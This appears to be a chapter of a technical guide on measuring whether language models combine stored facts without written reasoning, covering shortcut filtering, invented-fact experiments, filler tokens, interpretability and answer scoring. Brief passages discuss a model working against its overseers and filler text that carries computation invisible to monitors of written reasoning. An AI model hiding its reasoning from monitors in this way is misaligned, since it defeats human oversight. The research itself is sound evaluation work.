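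When a question tests facts stored in the model, there are no documents to inspect, so the tester has to consider what the training text contained. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 questions from *MQuAKE* and counted how often the first entity and the answer occur together in Wikipedia. More than two-thirds of the pairs occurred together at least once. One question asks for the headquarters of the company that makes Fanta. If "Fanta" often appeared near "Atlanta" in the training text, a model can answer without first identifying the Coca-Cola Company.

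Some of the counts are hard to believe. Ju and colleagues report 25,834 joint occurrences of Fanta and Atlanta, which looks like the result of a search that also matched "fantasy" and "fantastic". A joint occurrence also doesn't prove that the model uses the link. Their evidence from knowledge editing is better. If an engineer edits a model so that the next Olympic host is France instead of Japan, the answer to "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?" should change to Europe, but a model that has tied the Games directly to Asia will still output "Asia". Ju and colleagues attribute about a fifth of failed multi-hop edits to such direct links, and in those cases the two entities tended to occur together more often.

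The commonest answer is a danger even when the first and last entities never meet. If the model that always answers "Velsk" in the six-triple example has also learned all six facts, all three two-hop questions count, and the tester will record a composability of 67% for a model that has combined nothing. The score that such a strategy earns is the guess rate:

guess rate = (questions with the commonest answer) / (all questions)

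The tester should calculate the share of questions that the most common answer would get right separately for each combination of relations, because a model can infer the type of answer from the wording. In a set that mixes towns, people and years, the most common answer might account for 10% of all questions while one town accounts for 60% of the questions about towns. Each combination should therefore have many possible answers, none of them dominant. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt aimed for question patterns in which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and applied the same limit to the hidden intermediate values.

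Balancing the answers does not show what a particular model will guess. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, checked for guesses by deleting parts of the question. They shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model completed either with "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question for that model. The first prompt detects answers that the model gives because they are popular, and the second detects a direct association between the song and the answer.

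This check removed 10–14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. Each model therefore had a different test set, so a fair comparison of two models would use only the questions that remained for both.

In the observatory example, if a model answers "Velsk" when the question leaves out the director's name, the tester discards two of the three questions, those about Tolland and Reth, and keeps only the one about Quill, whose observatory is in Orrin. A model that always answers "Velsk" now scores zero, as it should. But a model that combines facts well, and guesses "Velsk" only when it lacks the information it needs, is also tested on just that one question, even though it would have answered the other two by combining the facts.

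A name can also reveal the answer to a single-fact question. *E-BERT* (2019) uses the example of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Guessing his native language from his name gives the wrong answer, "Italian", but the same method works for most people in LAMA. The researchers made a harder version of LAMA by deleting triples whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Apple" for the maker of the Apple Watch. They then asked BERT whether each part of a person's name was common in a given country or language, and deleted the triple if BERT linked the name to the correct answer.

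A name in a two-hop question can reveal both the bridge entity and the answer. One chain used by Khandelwal and Pavlick links the Toyota Alphard to its maker, Toyota, and then to the company's headquarters in the city of Toyota. Greenblatt excluded less obvious shortcuts such as "17th US president", a phrase that occurs so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that it is practically another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday is therefore closer to one hop than to two.

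The last shortcut is having seen the question itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, in which the training text contains the test items or close copies of them, from task contamination, in which it contains many examples of the same kind of problem. A model that has practised on ten thousand similar problems may be completing a familiar pattern, even if the test problem is new. For two-hop questions, task contamination is mainly a reason to report what practice the model had, because a model with no practice may fail by misunderstanding the format.

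Testers can check whether a model has memorised a question by editing it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with mathematics problems. A model that has memorised an answer is likely to repeat it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail to give it after a rewording that keeps the meaning. In the example graph, the tester would replace Tolland with Quill and see whether the answer changes from Velsk to Orrin. This test can detect that a model has memorised the question, but not that it has learned from other documents that Tolland lives in Velsk and Quill lives in Orrin, since its answer will then change correctly with the name.

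### The construction of SOCRATES

In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues combined several of these checks in a dataset called SOCRATES. Its questions chain two facts from Wikidata. A question of this type is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States.

Yang and colleagues began by choosing which relations to combine. This matters because people often state some combinations directly. A biography that names someone's birthplace will usually name the country too, so a model could answer a question about the country of a birthplace without combining two facts. Few biographies mention who hosted the Olympics in the year the person was born, so a question about the host is less likely to allow this shortcut.

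Even well-chosen relations can leave a shortcut, as the Johansson example shows. She is American, so many pages mention both her and the United States for reasons unrelated to the Olympics. Yang and colleagues therefore searched 4.8 billion documents for each pair of first entity and answer, and removed the pairs that occurred together. These documents served as a proxy for the training text of the leading models, which the companies behind them do not publish. The remaining 7,232 cases cover 17 combinations of relations and four types of bridge entity, including countries and years.

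The other checks depend on the model under test. Prompts that omit part of the question, like those of Biran and colleagues, show which answers the model could have guessed. Yang and colleagues also excluded answers in which the model writes out the bridge entity. A model told to answer immediately may still reply that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the Games were in the United States that year. This answer is correct, but the model reached it by written reasoning, so it should count neither as latent composition nor as a failure.

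Yang and colleagues found that 85.3% of an earlier dataset was open to a shortcut, and measured composability fell to about a third of its previous value once they removed the shortcuts. Older composability figures from unfiltered questions may well be too high, but dividing them by three would not correct them, because exposure to shortcuts varies between datasets.

On the filtered questions, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, had a composability of 7.6% without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. The second figure serves as a control because it shows that the model understood the questions and could use both facts, so obscure wording or missing knowledge can't explain the low first figure. Newer models do considerably better without written reasoning.

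### How the mix of relations decides the headline figure

Composability was 7.6% overall, but it was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. If the overall figure is a plain average over cases, country questions made up at most 9% of them, since 0.09 × 84.5% alone gives 7.6%.

Another tester could draw on the same two kinds of question in other proportions. If a share *w* of the questions has a country as the bridge and the rest have a year, the same model scores

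overall composability = *w* × 84.5% + (1 − *w*) × 5.7%

| Share of country questions | Overall composability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 76.6% |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher reporting the last figure would probably conclude that latent composition works, and one reporting the first would conclude that it hardly exists.

Other datasets show the same sensitivity. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap of one small Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. When Greenblatt kept the general design but selected facts that seemed better known, the two-hop accuracy of Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%.

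It is not clear why countries are so much easier than years. A model has perhaps two hundred countries to choose from, and an entity's name or language often suggests the right one. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the kind of name-based clue that *E-BERT* describes, except that here the clue points to the bridge instead of the answer. The SOCRATES filters check for links between the first entity and the answer, so they would not necessarily catch a first hop that the model guesses correctly from a name.

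The tester should therefore choose the mix before testing and report results for each combination of relations separately. Weighting each type of bridge equally prevents the largest group from dominating, but it is still a choice. For the two types above, it gives 45.1%. If the test is for a particular use, such as answering questions from hospital staff, the mix should match the questions the staff actually ask.

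### What strict filtering costs

Each check removes questions unevenly. SOCRATES has an average of about 425 cases for each of its 17 combinations, before the tester applies the model-specific checks and drops the questions whose single facts the model doesn't know. If 40 cases remain for one combination and the model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. In an extreme case, Yu and colleagues could not report composability for three models without chat training, because the consistency rule left each model with fewer than five usable questions at every chain length.

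The surviving questions may also be harder. Famous people and places appear on the same pages as many other people and places, so a search for joint occurrences mostly removes questions about them and leaves questions about obscure ones. The WikiProfile results showed that models recall obscure facts less reliably, and a model that recalled a fact once when asked directly may fail to recall it while answering a longer question.

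*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect rare pairings to be hard. The researchers trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text contained single facts and also statements that combined them, some of which gave, for example, the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. For the other group, it contained only single facts. In the most successful version, the models correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the first group but 1% of those about the second, although they correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group.

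Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined statements is necessary for latent composition. Their success rate for the exposed group probably includes some plain recall, because the training text combined facts about those same people, and they suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular individuals. Even so, the experiment makes the threefold fall on filtered questions harder to interpret. A filter on joint occurrences removes entities that the training text connects with others and keeps those that mostly appear in isolation. Some of the fall is then due to lost shortcuts, and some may be due to the model having had less training relevant to the remaining questions.

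To check whether familiarity explains the higher scores on rejected questions, a tester can keep those questions and match them with accepted ones. The matched questions should use the same relations, involve equally well-known entities and rest on single facts that the model recalls equally reliably. If the model still scores much higher on the rejected questions, familiarity is not the reason. However, the comparison can't distinguish a shortcut from practice in combining facts about those entities, because both come from the same documents.

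When a model's training data are closed, searching public text cannot rule out a shortcut. A pair that never occurs in 4.8 billion public documents may occur in a licensed book, a private transcript or text that another model wrote for training. A search can also miss a page that uses a nickname or another language. Ju and colleagues treated Wikipedia as an adequate stand-in for Dolma, a broader collection, because the frequencies of their pairs in the two had a correlation of 0.74. That correlation is fairly strong, but it leaves nearly half the variation unexplained, and a filter has to be right about individual pairs. Missed pairs let shortcuts through, which makes composability look too high.

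With an open model, the tester can look inside it for signs of the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick read the intermediate layers of a Llama 3 model as if each were about to produce a word. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish answer. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the right year appeared with no detectable trace of the director. The model may have learned a direct route from the film to the year, or the method may have failed to detect the director's name. Finding the bridge doesn't settle whether the model used it either, since Biran and colleagues, using a different method, could read the bridge in 41–78% of the cases that their models got wrong.

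Researchers can also ask questions that nobody would have had a reason to answer in print. Greenblatt joins unrelated facts through numbers, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but a text is unlikely to have linked the two for that reason. The range of such questions is narrow. All of them depend on a number and some also require addition, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for observatories and towns. Invented facts rule out existing links more completely, though Balesni and colleagues found that models combine them less readily.

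## Whether models combine facts, with and without written reasoning

A multi-hop question tests different abilities depending on whether the model may write out its reasoning or must answer at once. Once the model has written down the bridge entity, it only has to answer an ordinary direct question. Only an immediate answer tests latent composition, so a multi-hop score is hard to interpret unless the tester states whether the model could write out its reasoning first.

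### What each version measures

With written reasoning, a model should answer nearly every two-hop question for which it can recall both facts. If it scores far lower, it may have misunderstood the questions, or it may need to recall a fact in the untrained direction. For example, if the training text had said only "Velsk is home to Harrow Observatory", the model would have to recall Velsk from the observatory's name, and would probably fail.

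People who hope to oversee models by reading their reasoning care more about the immediate answers, because these show what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. But two-hop trivia is an imperfect stand-in for a harmful plan. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model working against its overseers may have the relevant facts in its prompt, or hold them very prominently in its weights, which may make them easier to combine than trivia.

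### Two invented facts

Models most clearly fail to combine facts when they have only just learned them. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people.

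For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step and once without it. For the other 243, the data included only the two single facts. Each item came in 30 wordings, which makes 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training items. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the 243 chains. The models had practised two-hop questions at length on the other chains and had seen every fact they needed, but they had never seen these facts combined.

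All four models learned the single facts, and they answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write the intermediate step, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, accuracy was no better than chance. To look for partial learning, the researchers examined the loss of the two open models, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The loss on the correct cities was nearly identical to the loss when the cities were shuffled among the questions, so these models had apparently not begun to assign higher probability to the right answers.

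The single-fact test reused questions from the training data, so on its own it shows only that the models could repeat answers from training. Their success with written reasoning is better evidence of recall, because they had to produce the same facts as steps in answers they had never seen. Llama's accuracy with written reasoning fell sharply when the researchers removed the worked examples with written steps from its training data, while its accuracy when answering immediately stayed at chance.

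### Two failed repairs and a proposed bottleneck

Balesni and colleagues then tried to repair the failure from inside the model. Llama 3, like most current language models, is a transformer, which processes text through layers in a fixed order. If it retrieves "Hay" at layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace at layer 10, it finds the name too late to look up the city. This could not fully explain the failure, because facts scattered evenly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, which would put accuracy near 50%, well above chance.

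The researchers tested the idea anyway by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, then training all the layers on two-hop examples. They ran the whole sequence twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

Their other attempted fix was an extra training objective that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes it. In one version, the activity at that point had to predict the bridge entity's name, and in the other it had to resemble the model's input representation of the name. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its immediate answers did not improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether finding the bridge entity would improve answers to new questions. The objective also didn't train the model to use the bridge entity for a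 second lookup.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies with the bridge entity, the name that links the two facts. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from "Russ is married to Hay", and to respond to "Hay" as an input from "Hay was born in Showing". To answer a two-hop question without written reasoning, it must use an internal representation formed for output as the input to another lookup, and nothing in training on single facts makes the two compatible. Writing the name removes the difficulty because the model then reads "Hay" like any other word.

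The small model trained on symbolic triples, described at the start, seems to have had the same difficulty. In related experiments with invented facts, transformers needed about twice as many parameters to learn two-hop questions as to learn the facts alone. That would make sense if a model had to store each fact twice, once for each hop.

### When immediate answers succeed

Llama 3 8B's immediate answers rose above chance when the two facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document. Accuracy held up when the researchers put irrelevant details about the couple between the two facts. With facts about three other chains in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, it dropped to chance, although the loss still showed some learning.

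The researchers count this as composition, but their own explanation allows for a simpler mechanism. When "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one document, training can make the model predict the city directly from "Russ", which is one of the shortcuts described in the previous section. The result is therefore poor evidence that the model uses Hay as an intermediate step. It is still useful to anyone who trains a model on documents, since putting related facts in the same document evidently helps.

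A design with one invented fact and one real fact avoids this problem. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt introduced it in 2025, using facts that link people to cities, and Balesni and colleagues extended it to 17 sets of facts. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for facts about her favourite language, such as who created it. Because she is invented, no document could have connected her with Scala's creator.

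Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. If its failures to recall the two kinds of fact were independent, it knew both facts for about 64% of the questions. Its composability would then be about 31%, or lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses.

Balesni and colleagues think a model cannot beat chance here by using a shortcut. This is convincing for favourite programming languages but less so for country of birth. In their example, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country from the name, much as BERT could guess people's native languages.

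The bottleneck theory also has difficulty explaining the results for half-invented facts, because the model learned to produce "Scala" as an output in the same way as "Hay". The difference may be due to how often each bridge entity appears and in what roles. Pretraining text mentions Scala in many contexts, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as the starting point for another fact, whereas Hay occurs in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their preliminary tests ruled out some simpler causes, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of reworded facts. In all 17 sets the invented fact came first, so the experiment did not test a newly taught second fact.

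### Facts supplied in the prompt

If the difficulty lies in retrieving stored facts, putting both facts in the prompt should remove it. Balesni and colleagues found that this helped Llama 3 8B, which gave correct immediate answers without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts of the relevant chain and of ten others, all in random order.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, reports much weaker results on a task that looks easier. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then lists three more people, each with the name of someone from the first group who was born in the same year. For example, it may give Ann's birth year as 1987 and Bob's as the same as Ann's. The model must then complete "Bob was born in the year of". The statements and the question take up about 100 tokens. Guessing randomly among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

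The models in the comparison had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on one trillion tokens of web text. They were base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Some were ordinary transformers, and others were linear models, which compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. When the prompt stated the required birth year directly, all of them were right at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of guessing, even when Allen-Zhu counted only the best of several training runs.

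The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Suppose a model solves a share *q* of the questions and guesses among the three years on the rest. Then

*q* + (1 − *q*)/3 = 0.5

which gives *q* = 0.25. These transformers were therefore solving about a quarter of the questions, and most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu also tried other wordings, answer formats and kinds of fact, without much change.

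Llama 3 8B is the same size as the largest of these models, so size can't explain why it did better, but it had much more training. Its close relative Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about fifteen times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models, and Balesni and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 8B further trained to follow instructions. The chance of guessing correctly also differs between the tests. Guessing at random among the eleven cities in Balesni and colleagues' prompt gives the right answer 9% of the time, so a score of 25% would count as a success there but a failure in the birth-year test.

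Detkov and colleagues' results showed that far larger models solve such problems easily. In similar tests, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible values at each hop. The model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, provided the prompt repeated the problem and the tables several times. Putting both facts in the prompt is therefore a good control for a test of stored knowledge, particularly with a small model. If the model fails even with both facts in the prompt, its failure on stored facts may have little to do with how it stores them.

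### Real facts and recent models

Two-hop tests that use real facts need no fine-tuning, so they can include the strongest commercial models. Greenblatt's January 2026 results on the number-based questions described in the previous section show how quickly immediate answers have improved. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

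The prompt's format accounts for much of the highest scores. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, which is text that adds no information.

| Model and question type | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two-hop | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three-hop | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two-hop | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three-hop | 5% | 7% |

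Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting. On a set of facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 improved, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%.

Missing knowledge explains little of the remaining failure in Claude Opus 4.5, the one model that Greenblatt checked. The model answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing.

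The Gemini scores are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would go straight to the answer, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. The model might still have done some reasoning that wasn't returned, but Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. A limit of 20 tokens per response left little room for hidden steps, and removing the limit hardly changed the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is also evidence against hidden reasoning, since it would have solved many of them with written reasoning.

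If each additional join succeeded 60% of the time, three-hop accuracy would be 0.6² = 36%, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. Four-hop accuracy would be 0.6³ ≈ 22%, but Gemini was near chance. This suggests a limit on the number of consecutive lookups, not just a steady build-up of errors. The comparison is rough because the questions at each length also differ in other ways.

Another of Greenblatt's tests compares recalling two facts with using one result to look up another. When asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, which a model can look up in parallel, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, they were right 7.3% and 36.0% of the time. Large models recall elements by atomic number very well, so they probably struggle to start a lookup from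 a value they have only just computed.

These figures no longer describe the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can answer questions that require more steps. In an informal comparison on 24 hand-written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each, it never did worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for either model. One group of prompts asks the model to find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how they identify the city, and each row of the table adds a step to the one above.

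| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The lowest non-zero scores mean little. Most surnames have five to nine letters, so a model that guesses has about five elements to choose from and may score 20% or even 30% by luck. Astra's 62% and 70% are much harder to explain by luck. These results show that longer immediate chains are possible, but not how common they are, because the prompts come from a small set that one person made up.

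### Computation without readable words

Results with filler are hard for a tester to classify, because a model that benefits from it is neither reasoning in readable words nor answering immediately. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens during the filler in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task used two-hop spelling questions, such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?" Adding dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help at all.

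To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues read the internal layers with the method that Khandelwal and Pavlick used to look for bridge entities. In a task that required adding two recalled numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still visible but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

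To test whether the model uses the values that can be read from its internal activity, the researchers also took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall and copied only the activity at the dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's most probable outputs, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The dots therefore carried information that affected the result, although the model evidently had other sources as well.

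People who monitor written reasoning can't learn anything from a row of dots, and one later model, Kimi K2.5, produced the filler itself in 71% of attempts when its instructions and examples called for it. But with access to the models' internal activity, Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, without training a decoder or supplying the right answers. Their tasks break neatly into known steps, though, which a real plan might not.

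### Where the second lookup fails

Other studies have looked for each of the two hops separately inside models. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, they checked whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was stronger when the prompt described him as the singer of that song than when it described someone else. To test the second, they checked whether the model used what it knew about him to complete the sentence. The evidence was stronger for the first hop than for the second.

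Biran and colleagues proposed a reason for the difference. They found that models tend to identify the bridge entity in early layers and carry out the second hop in later ones, so a model that finishes the first hop too late has already passed the layers that could have supplied the second fact. To test this, they copied internal activity from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which gave it another chance to look up the second fact. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is an upper limit on what the repair could achieve in practice, because trying many combinations of layers gives many chances of success.

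The same delay occurs when the first hop starts from a picture. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed models a photograph of a subject such as the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it was in, so the model had to recognise the glacier before recalling the fact. They kept only images the model could identify, and compared its answers with those of the text-only model it was built on, or with its own answers to text questions. Eleven of the fourteen models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 19%, while its text-only counterpart scored 30%.

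In the three weak models that Venhoff and colleagues examined, the identity of the pictured object became clear only in the middle to late layers. In two models with little or no such loss, it became clear early on. Inserting activity from the early layers of the text-only models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when it was inserted at random positions. Copying the models' own later activity back to earlier layers, as Biran and colleagues had done, recovered only 13%. A late first hop therefore seems to cause failures, but copying later activity back does not reliably fix them.

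Written reasoning often helped here too, by having the model name the object before recalling anything about it. Pixtral-Large's score rose from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% its text-only counterpart scored with written reasoning. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve.

A late first hop may also help explain why GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains of facts. Commentators describe Astra as a looped transformer, which sends its internal activity through the same layers more than once. If the model finds the bridge entity late in one pass, it could still use it to look up the next fact on the following pass. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, and the informal results aren't enough to choose between the two explanations.

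Training can also teach models to combine two facts when they could not do so before. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts for long after the models had memorised their examples. The models eventually developed circuits, sets of internal components that work together, for joining two facts. These circuits failed on facts that had never been part of a two-hop example. The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts was also crucial. Balesni and colleagues used one two-hop fact for every two single facts in their own training data, and they acknowledge that this ratio may have been too low for their models to learn a general method.

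A model can also use both two-hop reasoning and a shortcut for the same sort of question. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits alongside shortcut ones. Because both can contribute to the same answer, it may be a mistake to classify every correct answer as one or the other.

### Why the designs disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the facts used. Balesni and colleagues got different results from the same Llama model by changing only where the two facts appeared, so the model's size and design can't explain the difference. The results seem to depend on whether training prepared a fact for use in a chain. The models had learned the facts in Balesni and colleagues' 243 test chains only in isolation, and the same was true of the facts in the questions that Wang's small transformers failed to answer. If so, the results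 on newly taught facts agree fairly well.

The training experiment by Karmim and colleagues shows that the training text may have to take a specific form. As described earlier, their models could combine facts about people who had already appeared in combined statements during training, but those statements helped only if they left out the bridge entity. When the text always named the friend along with the friend's birthday, two-hop accuracy on new questions about these people was 2%. When it gave the birthday without naming the friend, accuracy was 54%. Naming the friend splits the statement into two familiar facts, so the model isn't trained to connect them itself. None of the training formats carried over to three-hop questions, where accuracy stayed at 1–2%.

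Real facts are different because many of them already appear in pretraining text in many contexts. Some will have served as the second half of an indirect description, which can give a model practice at combining facts. Others will have appeared next to the final answer, which can give it a shortcut. The type of bridge entity also matters, as the contrast between countries and years in SOCRATES showed.

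The studies also tested different models. Greenblatt asked GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro the same questions, so the gap of about 50 points between them reflects progress from one model to the other, apart from any effect of the prompt format. The strongest model that Balesni and colleagues trained was GPT-4o, from 2024, so their result doesn't settle whether a late-2026 model could combine two facts learned from separate documents. A company that trained a model on its own graph would want to know whether it could.

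To find out, the company would have to run the immediate test on its own facts, along with a version that allows written reasoning and a version that puts both facts in the prompt. It should use the same number of worked examples and the same filler or repetition for every model, and reject any immediate answer that names the bridge entity. If a model succeeds with written reasoning and with the facts in the prompt but fails when answering immediately from memory, it knows the facts and understands the questions but lacks latent composition, the ability to combine those facts without written reasoning.

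## Scoring the answers and comparing the three tiers

Suppose a tester asks which observatory Mira Tolland directs, and the model replies "Harrow". A program that accepts only "Harrow Observatory" will mark this wrong. If these scoring errors are more common in one tier than in another, they will look like a difference in what the model can do.

### Matching answers to names

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed one, usually after a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared it with human judgments of 141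 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

If exact match rejected 42% of correct answers in both tiers, true scores of 80% on direct questions and 60% on reverse ones would fall to 46% and 35%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 12. If it rejected 42% of correct answers only in the reverse tier, a model that was right 80% of the time in both directions would score 80% on direct questions and 46% on reverse ones. Such uneven errors are quite likely, because the tiers require different kinds of answer, and people's names vary in different ways from the names of institutions.

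A more lenient rule accepts a response if any of the entity's listed names appears in it. In Feng and colleagues' sample, this reduced the number of wrongly rejected answers from 48 to 19 but also accepted two wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* used such a rule for SOCRATES and had to exclude responses that listed several candidates, like the options in a multiple-choice question. The rule would also accept "Not Velsk but Orrin" when the correct answer is "Velsk".

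Text-similarity scores give partial credit instead. The usual one, token F1, combines the share of the response's words that are in the expected answer (*P*) with the share of the expected answer's words that are in the response (*R*):

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

If the expected answer is "Harrow Observatory", the scores are:

| Response | F1 |
|---|---|
| "Harrow Observatory" | 1.00 |
| "Harrow" | 0.67 |
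| "Mira Tolland directs Harrow Observatory" | 0.57 |
| "Senn Observatory" (wrong) | 0.50 |

A correct sentence scores barely more than a wrong name. The answers in the reverse tier are people, so a wrong name there usually scores zero. A model that always named the wrong observatory and the wrong director would therefore score 50% on direct questions and 0% on reverse ones, which would look like a reversal curse.

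### Grading by a model

A language model can also judge whether a response means the same as the expected answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with others on mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. It measures each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

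| Scoring method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model grader that sees the expected answer | 0.97–0.98 |
| Model grader that does not | 0.72 |
| Separate true-or-false judgment of each option | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the highest likelihood | 0.07 |

Having the expected answer mattered more than the grader's size. A 1.7-billion-parameter grader reached 0.97 with the expected answer, while a 671-billion-parameter grader reached only 0.72 without it. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once, so the grader's instructions should specify how to treat both.

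A grader that is given the expected answer still depends on the list of accepted names. On a later set of 384 answers, Feng and colleagues found that such a grader rejected about 20% of the correct ones and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones, mainly because the lists were incomplete or out of date. Two smaller models trained to recognise equivalent answers scored wrong answers too high, with averages of 0.40 and 0.32 out of 1. Using invented facts largely avoids incomplete lists, because the tester decides what every entity is called.

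For WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared graders built on models from two companies and found that the graders agreed on 98.2% of answers. High agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, so people should still check a sample from each tier. In the data that Feng and colleagues used to develop their method, a grader given the expected answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted only 5. Most of the checking should therefore go to answers marked wrong.

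The tester also has to decide how to count refusals. Luo and colleagues report precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 20 of 100 reverse questions and gets 18 right has a precision of 90% and a recall of 18%. Recall should be the main score in every tier, because a model that declines to answer has not produced the fact.

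### Why the tiers need the same format

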